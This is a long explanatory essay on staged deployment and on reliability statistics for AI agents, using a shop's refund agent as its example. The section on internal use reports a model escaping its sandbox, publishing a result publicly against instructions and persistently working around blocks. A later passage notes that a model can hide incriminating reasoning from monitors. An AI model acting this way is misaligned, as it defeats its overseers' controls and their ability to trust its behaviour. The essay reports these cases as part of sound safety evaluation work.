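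A pilot that includes all the main steps is expensive, and some companies in the RAND study preferred to go straight from the laboratory to a commercial plant. Merrow and colleagues also doubted that small plants could remove the main risk. They counted a step as proven only if a commercial plant had already used it, and they advised that demonstration plants use equipment of the same size as the later commercial plants would.

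### RAND's 44 pioneer plants

The RAND study covered 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some new technology. The 34 firms that supplied the data had spent an average of $175 million per plant, in 1980 dollars. Merrow and colleagues measured a plant's performance by its average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of the output it was designed for.

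Companies usually plan for a plant to produce 85% to 95% of its design output. The 43 plants with performance data averaged 72%. Of these, 22 fell short of 85%, and ten produced 50% or less. Merrow and colleagues calculated that if a hypothetical shale-oil plant produced 50% of its design output instead of 85%, the price needed for a 15% return would rise from under $40 a barrel to over $60.

They then looked for facts known early in a project that would predict performance. Their equation is

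performance = 85.77 − 9.69N + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

N is the number of process steps new to commercial use. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material balances that came from data on earlier plants. These balances are equations for the energy and materials entering and leaving each step, and engineers need them to size the equipment. W is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble the developers had with waste, and S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise.

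Suppose a company plans a liquid-processing plant with three new steps. It has data from earlier plants for 40% of the balances and rates its waste problems at 2. If it introduced only one of the new steps, data from earlier plants would cover 80% of the balances.

| Term | Three new steps | One new step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| New steps | −29.07 | −9.69 |
| Balances from earlier plants | +13.20 | +26.40 |
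| Waste problems | −8.24 | −8.24 |
| Solids | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted performance | 61.7% | 94.2% |

The standard error is 9.3 percentage points, so the first prediction has a range of roughly 43% to 80%. The range would be wider for a plant outside the sample.

The number of new steps predicted performance better than their share of all the steps or of the cost. Merrow and colleagues suggest this is because the steps are linked, so a cheap one can stop the whole plant as easily as an expensive one. The nine plants without new steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the rest. New steps and balances together explained about 80% of the variation in performance, and all four variables explained 90%.

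Once the researchers had accounted for new steps, the total number of steps in a plant made no difference to its performance. To their surprise, the number of proven steps that nobody had connected before made no difference either. This is some evidence against the view that new combinations of good components are a main source of failure. However, a sample of 43 plants could easily miss a moderate effect, and a pipe carrying a known liquid is a simpler interface than a sentence passed from a model to a tool. The size of a plant was also unrelated to its performance, perhaps because many of the large plants used equipment that had already worked at that size.

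The 90% figure probably overstates how well the equation predicts, and the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. Merrow and colleagues had more than 400 items of data on each plant, chose four variables that worked well, and checked the predictions on the same 43 plants. Firms volunteered and largely chose which plants to report, and 14 other plants dropped out because of missing data. Engineers rated the waste problems after they knew how the plant had turned out. The equation also gives 119% for a plant with no new steps, complete data and no waste problems, which is higher than most plants can reach. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explains how to apply the equations to a new plant, but the plants studied date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Merrow and colleagues advised firms to fit a similar equation to their own records.

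They also advised companies not to introduce several new steps in one plant if they could introduce them separately. George Mueller did the opposite with the Saturn V, but his case fits an exception they made for plants whose real purpose is to test new technology at full size. Apollo 4 was a test flight, whereas most chemical plants have to earn money from the start. Designers who start on a second plant before the first is running lose much of what they could learn from it, because the worst problems appear after start-up.

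### Flyvbjerg's case for repetition

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) argues that large projects succeed when they repeat a standard unit quickly. Builders can use what they learn from each unit on the next. Each unit also starts working as soon as it is finished, so a wind farm can sell electricity from its first turbines while workers install the rest. A dam or nuclear reactor that is 95% complete produces nothing. Finishing quickly also leaves less time for prices, politics or demand to change.

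Flyvbjerg's first example is a programme he helped to plan, which built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal from three basic designs and finished years early. The planners completed the designs before construction began, so the speed did not come from doing both at once. Flyvbjerg considers it a mistake to build from unfinished designs.

The Madrid metro is a harder case, because a railway tunnel doesn't look like something a builder can repeat. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Flyvbjerg's account of how Manuel Melis Maynar, the metro's president, added 56 kilometres and 37 stations between 1995 and 1999, and another 75 kilometres and 39 stations by 2003. Melis had three rules:

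- No monuments: every station followed the same modular design.
- No new technology: he used only trains, signals and building methods that had worked elsewhere. Crossrail's trains, by contrast, needed new signalling software.
- Speed: he worked out how much tunnel one boring machine and its team could dig efficiently, usually three to six kilometres in 200 to 400 days, and hired enough teams to meet the schedule. At times six machines were digging at once.

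The teams competed and compared notes in the evenings, and Melis could see which ones did best and hire them again. Flyvbjerg estimates that Melis built at half the usual cost and twice the usual speed. Madrid's success doesn't show which rule mattered most. The second rule, which is close to RAND's advice, might have produced much of the benefit even if every station had looked different.

### What the overrun figures show

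Flyvbjerg's broader evidence comes from a database of about 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives the same averages for nuclear, wind and solar power, along with the number of projects behind them:

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
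|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 16% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 0% |

A separate dataset supports the two ends of this ranking. Boston University researchers collected data on 662 energy projects from 83 countries and found an average overrun of 102.5% for nuclear plants. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports that solar carried the lowest risk.

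*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) ranks 11,011 projects by type and describes the four types with the lowest overruns (solar, transmission lines, wind and pipelines) as modular by nature. The middle of the ranking supports Flyvbjerg's argument less well. Roads and fossil-fuel power plants both overran by 16% on average, close to the 13% for wind farms, but few people would call a coal plant modular. A stricter test would have independent judges rate how modular each type is before seeing its overruns.

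A few disasters can also raise an average well above the typical result. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives an average overrun of 96% for hydroelectric dams but a median of 32%. Someone planning a single dam needs the median to estimate a typical overrun and the average to account for the risk of a ruinous one.

Modularity is also hard to separate from size. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a dataset in which the average capacity was 35 megawatts for wind projects and 987 megawatts for nuclear projects. The wind projects might have stayed closer to budget because they were small. An overrun also measures how wrong the forecast was, not whether the project was worth its cost. A company that has built fifty solar farms can forecast the cost of the next one accurately even if that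 farm is a poor investment.

Four American reactors show that factory-made parts are not enough. Their design moved much of the work from the site to factories, which was supposed to make construction simpler and faster. Flyvbjerg reports that construction began in March 2013 and that one reactor was already 14 months late by June. Problems in making the sections caused much of the delay at another. In 2017 the owner of two of the reactors abandoned them half-finished. The sections were modular, but nobody had yet proved them through repetition, so in RAND's terms they were new steps. Flyvbjerg also notes that reactors became harder and more expensive to build with experience in most countries with data, but not in South Korea, so large reactors can apparently benefit from repetition too.

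He accepts that some projects, such as dams and big bridges, can't be fully divided, and advises dividing them as far as possible, as Melis did with his tunnels. This helps with construction more than with testing. A dam's builders can practise pouring concrete on one section after another, but they can't test how the whole dam holds water until it is complete. The builders of the Soviet N1 had a similar problem with its thirty first-stage engines.

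### A hundred identical agents

Copies of an AI agent are in one way better modules than wind turbines or schools. Even a builder's hundredth school is on a different site from the others, but the shop can start a hundred copies of its refund agent in minutes, and each runs the same model and software as the one it tested.

The shop can turn RAND's two strongest predictors into questions about its own system, though their coefficients don't apply to software. It can ask how many parts of the next release have never been in live use, such as a new model, a payment tool or a second language, and introduce them separately where it can. It can also ask how many of its assumptions come from records of real customers rather than a programmer's guesses.

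Exact copying has disadvantages, however. Melis learnt from the differences between his tunnelling teams, but running a hundred copies of one agent gives the shop more cases without showing whether another design would do better. Copies also share their faults. Suppose a hundred clerks each handle 100 claims under a new policy, and each clerk independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. On average, 100 of the 10,000 claims go wrong, usually because of one or two clerks. If a hundred copies of an agent handle the claims instead, and there is a 1% chance that they all misread the policy together, the average is still 100 wrong claims, but either all 10,000 go wrong or none do. Adding copies increases the number of claims affected by such a common-cause failure without making the failure less likely.

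Flyvbjerg's story about Planet Labs shows when identical units are safe. In 2014 the company lost 26 of its small satellites when the rocket carrying them exploded. The loss hardly affected the company, because its nine other launches had succeeded and it could quickly build replacements. The satellites were alike but didn't all depend on one rocket, whereas all the copies of the refund agent depend on one model.

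### When copies affect one another

Agents that work well alone can also interfere with one another. Suppose the shop sets aside $5,000 a day for goodwill payments and tells the agent to check the remaining balance before it pays. When $300 is left, twenty copies read the balance in the same second, and each pays its customer $300. The shop has now spent $5,700 more than it intended, although every copy followed its instructions. A test with one copy would pass every time. The fix is to make the ledger reserve the money before it confirms a payment; a better model would not help.

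Retries can cause a similar problem. If the payment system slows down, one agent that tries again after five seconds does no harm, but a thousand agents doing the same may overload the system just as it recovers.

Copies of an AI system can affect each other, and the opportunities for this grow faster than the number of copies. Going from ten copies to a hundred multiplies the number of pairs by 110, from 45 to 4,950. In most pairs, the two copies will never affect each other, but they might if they share a budget, a stock record or a memory. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with separate tasks pooled what they found.

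Mirto and colleagues found that research on several agents working together relies mainly on benchmarks. The shop can't learn from these benchmarks how often a hundred copies of its own agent will interfere with one another.

The shop can measure this more easily than a chemical company, which wouldn't build a full-size factory only to test it. The shop can run all hundred copies for a night against a replica of its ledger, with simulated customers and a slow payment system. That test could reveal both the overspent budget and the surge of retries, but not how real people will respond to a larger release. For example, a customer may discover that a certain phrase gets a refund without a photograph and post it online. In a pilot with fifty customers, probably nobody would look for such a phrase.

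## How many trials are needed at each stage

A pilot with fifty customers has only about a 5% chance of running into a fault that affects one customer in 1,000, so a clean pilot is weak evidence that no such fault exists. The shop can calculate this chance before it decides how many cases to run.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent fails on a share p of its tasks and its runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

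(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.1%, because an agent that failed more often than that would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day.

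Surgeons have put too much trust in results with no adverse events. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Those limits correspond to about 750 and 25 patients.

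The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this practice can make a side effect look more common than it is.

The same formula gives the chance of seeing a known type of fault at least once, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the results are:

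| Runs | Upper bound if all succeed | Failures a day at that bound, in a million tasks | Chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

The shop can use the rule to decide how many clean runs it needs before the next stage. After n clean runs, the next m tasks should contain at most about 3 × m ÷ n failures on average. If the shop follows 3,000 clean runs with 30,000 live requests, it should be prepared for 30 failures. The shop may accept 30 overpayments of $40, which would cost it $1,200. But if each failure would show a customer somebody else's records, the shop needs many more test runs or a much smaller release.

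### Sizing a canary release

A new version of the agent will usually have some failures, so the shop also needs to know whether it fails more often than the old one. Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the higher rate that the shop wants to detect. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real rise of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 7,700 cases in each group. On average, about 77 of the old version's cases would fail, and about 116 of the new version's.

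With 10,000 requests a day and a 5% canary, the new version handles 500 requests a day and needs just over two weeks to reach 7,700. The shop can shorten this to about ten days by comparing the canary with all the requests the old version handles. The larger comparison group gives a more precise estimate of the old version's rate, so the canary needs only about 4,800 requests.

Small differences take far longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 cases in each group. Rare faults are also hard to compare, since detecting a rise from one to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 cases in each group. A canary release can therefore catch a common new fault within weeks, but for rare and serious faults the shop has to rely more on fault injection and other tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation.

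### Checking the results every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies if the shop analyses the results once, after the planned number of cases. If it checks them repeatedly and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, each check is another opportunity for a false alarm, and the overall rate rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. The increase is smaller than it would be if each check used entirely new data, because successive checks share most of their cases.

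One remedy is to divide the 5% among the checks. With ten checks, the shop would raise an alarm only if a result had less than a 0.5% chance of occurring between equally good versions. To keep 80% power at the last check, it would then need about 13,100 cases in each group instead of 7,700. Methods developed for clinical trials need fewer extra cases because they require very strong evidence at the early checks and close to the usual amount at the last. The shop should still stop the agent at once after a single disastrous failure, such as a $50,000 refund for a pair of boots.

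Repeating a test can also produce a false pass. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing a 3,000-run test without a failure. If a team reruns the test after each of ten small changes, none of which helps, there is a 40% chance that the agent will pass at least one of the ten tests. Anyone who sees only the passed test will be misled, so the team should also keep a record of the failed ones.

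### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the shop makes 3,000 runs by putting 300 claims through the agent ten times each, and the agent's success depends entirely on the claim, the shop has only 300 independent observations. The upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Repeating claims is still useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, but a tight bound on its failure rate requires many different claims.

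*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It assumes independent runs and fixed conditions. The average number of failures doesn't depend on independence, as the comparison of a hundred copies with a hundred clerks showed, but a shared fault makes failures occur together.

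The paper also calculates failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers that the model should have refused to give, and the broadest adds gibberish. The shop must similarly decide whether a wrong promise in a chat counts as a failure if the agent pays the right amount. It should choose the definition before the test, when nobody yet knows which one would make the agent look better.

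Another assumption is that the agent's use stays the same. A clean test on October's claims is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the weeks after Christmas, when more customers return gifts without a receipt. Dishonest customers will also change their stories once they learn which ones work.

Finally, the calculations count only failures that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the shop notices a share d of failures, the rule of three becomes

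p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

Customers complain when they receive too little money but seldom when they receive too much. If the shop notices only a fifth of its failures, 3,000 apparently clean cases give an upper bound of 0.5% on the true failure rate. A rise in failures is also harder to detect in the canary, because a rise from 1% to 1.5% would appear as a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%, which takes about 39,000 cases in each group to detect. The shop could estimate how many errors go unreported by checking a random sample of refunds against the policy.

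### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

For a model that answers billions of queries, the rule of three requires more test runs than a developer can carry out. To learn more from each test query, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that the query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will probably look safe in a single run, because it produces a harmful answer only about once in 1,000 runs.

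Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
4. Extend the line to the riskiest query in a much larger set, and convert its score back into a probability.

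The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The theory implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. Then −ln p has halved from about 8 to about 4. If it keeps halving, the chance will be about 14% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 37% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would most likely have seen no harmful answer.

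Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

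To save computing, these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5. But sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries means generating a million answers, which removes much of the saving in computing.

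Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reduce the computation needed for a related kind of forecast by taking more samples on the harder problems. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects the estimate for the steering. Steering makes rare failures easier to measure, but it also produces many of them, which could be dangerous even during a test if the model is an agent with real tools.

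Jones and colleagues assumed that test and live queries come from the same source, and their larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found serious errors over a much shorter range. They used real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050, and the result was too low by a factor of about 60.

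Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a small test set may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of message. If one customer in 5,000 knows a phrase that gets a refund without a photograph, a test with 500 customers will probably miss it, and no method of fitting a line to the ordinary customers' scores can reveal it. They therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 to 60, but it doesn't help a shop that buys its model from someone else.

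The forecasts are most useful as warnings. If one predicts a serious failure within the next 100,000 queries, the developer can act before it happens. A forecast of no serious failure is weaker evidence, because the test set may lack the queries that would cause one.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic with much higher stakes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study from 2016, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. All the figures below use 95% confidence:

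| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million miles is 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators can adapt as evidence comes in.

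*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put such a car on the road without taking precautions, so the miles should add to the confidence engineers already have. For example, suppose the refund agent either has no serious fault or has one that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If component tests have already made the shop 90% sure that there is no fault, 3,000 clean runs reduce the chance of one from 10% to about 0.5%. A shop that was only 50% sure would still have a 5% chance of a fault after the same runs. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and the starting confidence needs its own evidence.

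Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now drives more miles than a 100-car fleet could. Earlier in 2026, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. But Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so it couldn't have used that evidence to decide whether to start carrying them.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo (2026) extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles by the end of March. By the end of June, Waymo had 271.3 million miles without a human driver and reported these rates per million miles:

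| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. The count could easily have been one or six by chance, but even the upper end of a 95% interval, about nine crashes, would be 85% fewer than expected. A difference this large takes much less evidence to establish than the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to assess them separately.

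Waymo also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that they don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The data exclude motorways, and the cities have little snow. Most of Waymo's analyses also pool the miles from every software version, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. The results therefore describe Waymo's record so far, and a new version needs its own tests before release.

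The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

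The overall 68% reduction depends on IIHS's judgement of which of the companies' reported crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. IIHS counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. If it had counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 36%.

Its main criticism is of the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. The records also contained hundreds of duplicates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could count the other companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates.

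## Releasing an AI system in stages

Waymo could compare its taxis with human drivers only after it had started carrying passengers. Developers of AI systems have the same difficulty, because some failures appear only in use. *Staged deployment* limits the damage by releasing a system in steps of growing exposure, each depending on evidence from the last. For the refund agent, the steps might look like this:

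| Stage | New evidence | Who bears the risk | What the shop can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the agent handles long and unusual tasks | Staff, and any outsiders it can reach | Access, but not what the agent has already sent out |
| Shadow running | What it would decide on live requests | Almost nobody, if the shop disconnects its tools | Nothing needs undoing |
| Trusted testers | How people respond to it | People who agreed to take part | Access and most payments |
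| Canary release | How it compares with the old version | Customers who did not volunteer | Access, and some payments |
| Wider access | Rare failures and the effects of heavy use | All customers | Access, but few payments or promises |
| More permissions | What it does with new tools and higher limits | Customers and the shop's owners | The setting, but not the actions already taken |

### Internal use

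Employees can use a system for longer and on more unusual tasks than a test set covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI limited and monitored the model's use but still saw failures that earlier tests had missed. When blocked, the model often kept looking for a workaround, whereas previous models usually stopped. In one case, it got out of its sandbox and published a result on a public website, despite instructions to post only on an internal channel.

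OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss steps that are acceptable individually but lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI then replayed a few of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is only moderate evidence, because OpenAI published no counts and the replays could not recreate the situations exactly. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards by 20 July, several weeks later.

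Internal use can also affect people outside the company. The model had published its result as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry but could not take the idea back, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, though no harm seems to have followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

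One response is to require a model to pass a review before internal use as well. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a 24-hour review in which staff ran about twelve assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A one-day review can catch obvious problems, but it can't include a task that takes a week, so monitoring is still needed.

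### Shadow running

During shadow running, the shop sends each customer's message to both the old and the new version of the agent but delivers only the old version's reply. It also replaces the new version's refund tool with one that only records the request, because otherwise some customers would get two refunds.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 daily requests. A clerk can read 100 of those 300 cases and decide which version was right. She should also read some of the 9,700 cases where they agree, because both versions may have made the same mistake. The comparison is fairest for the first reply, because the customer's later messages respond to the old version.

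Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI similarly ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more convincing than one based on invented tasks, but the flags cover only misbehaviour that a monitor detected. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so some of the reduction could be due to better concealment.

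Other tests suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test designed to induce models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

### A pipeline with seven stages

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a complete upgrade process that includes shadow running. They designed it for robots, whose skills are software modules that developers replace from time to time. Applied to the refund agent, its seven stages look like this:

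| Stage | What the shop does with the new version |
|---|---|
| 1. Registration | Records the version and its changes without activating it |
| 2. Compatibility validation | Checks that other components can still call it, that existing rules cover what it may do, that it behaves as expected, and that the shop can recover if it fails |
| 3. Sandbox evaluation | Runs it in isolation on ordinary cases and injected faults |
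| 4. Shadow deployment | Runs it beside the old version on live requests |
| 5. Gated activation | Switches it on, perhaps with extra approvals |
| 6. Online monitoring | Watches for new errors, rule violations and repeated retries |
| 7. Rollback and audit | Restores the old version if necessary and keeps a record |

Qin and colleagues simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They wrote six good upgrades and eight faulty ones for each of these three skills. The first checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. The six faulty upgrades that got through were borderline cases.

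In the next experiment, they ran six rounds of upgrades 15 times under three policies, with these results in the final round:

| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged process avoided every unsafe activation but kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task success (1.9 of 7.4 points). These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the staged process preserves most of the benefit, but with only 15 runs, the 5.5-point gap between immediate and staged upgrades could be due to chance. By the rule of three, if the rounds were independent, seeing no unsafe activations in 90 rounds is also consistent with a true rate of about 3% per round.

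The process may have lost some of the improvement by rejecting good upgrades. In another experiment it caught every faulty upgrade, but apparently turned away between 54% and 64% of the good ones, with the highest share under the strictest rules. (Qin and colleagues label this figure a false *accept* rate, which doesn't fit with catching every fault.)

Shadow running accounted for 40% of the detections before activation. It was the only stage to catch upgrades that retried too often, a problem that appeared only under more realistic timing. Without shadow running, the rate of unsafe activations would have risen from zero to 6.2%, and without sandbox tests it would have risen to 12.5%. Qin and colleagues calculated these figures from records of the complete process, but a smaller rerun without shadow running gave similar results.

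All of these experiments were simulated, and Qin and colleagues designed the faults to fail at least one of their four compatibility checks. Real faults may pass all four, so the detection rates are probably overestimates.

### Trusted testers

Outside testers bring tasks that the developer did not think of, and they have agreed to take part. hugobowne's *Section 1* dates the first internal use of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 selected partners through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it didn't plan to make this model generally available, but hoped that users could eventually deploy models of its class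 safely.

Anthropic wanted this stage to help protect software as well as provide information about the model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) relays the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. The partners included firms that build or maintain critical software and could repair the flaws, so this stage could reduce the risks of a later release as well as help to assess them.

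InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the restriction unusual, but OpenAI soon did something similar. In June, it initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the request of the US administration. OpenAI's chief executive reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

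In November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in a security programme called Daybreak Red. On the day of the limited release, OpenAI gave all Daybreak Red customers the previous cyber model, which had a longer record.

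Trusted testers are rarely typical users, so testing with them can hide failures. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of clear requests and 6% of confused ones, and that 5% of volunteers' requests are confused, compared with 30% of all customers' requests. The agent would then fail on 1.25% of volunteers' requests and 2.5% of all customers' requests, so its failure rate would double after release without any change to the agent.

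The shop can correct for this by measuring the two kinds of request separately and weighting them by their share among all customers (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%). But it needs enough confused volunteers to measure the 6%, and weighting can't make up for a missing group, so a trial with no dishonest volunteers can't measure how the system handles fraud.

### Canary releases and slow harms

A canary release avoids this bias if the shop chooses the customers at random. The shop should keep each customer on one version, compare the old and new versions over the same dates, and decide in advance what would stop the release. It might expand the release from 1% of customers to 5% and then 25%, staying at each size until it has the number of cases calculated earlier.

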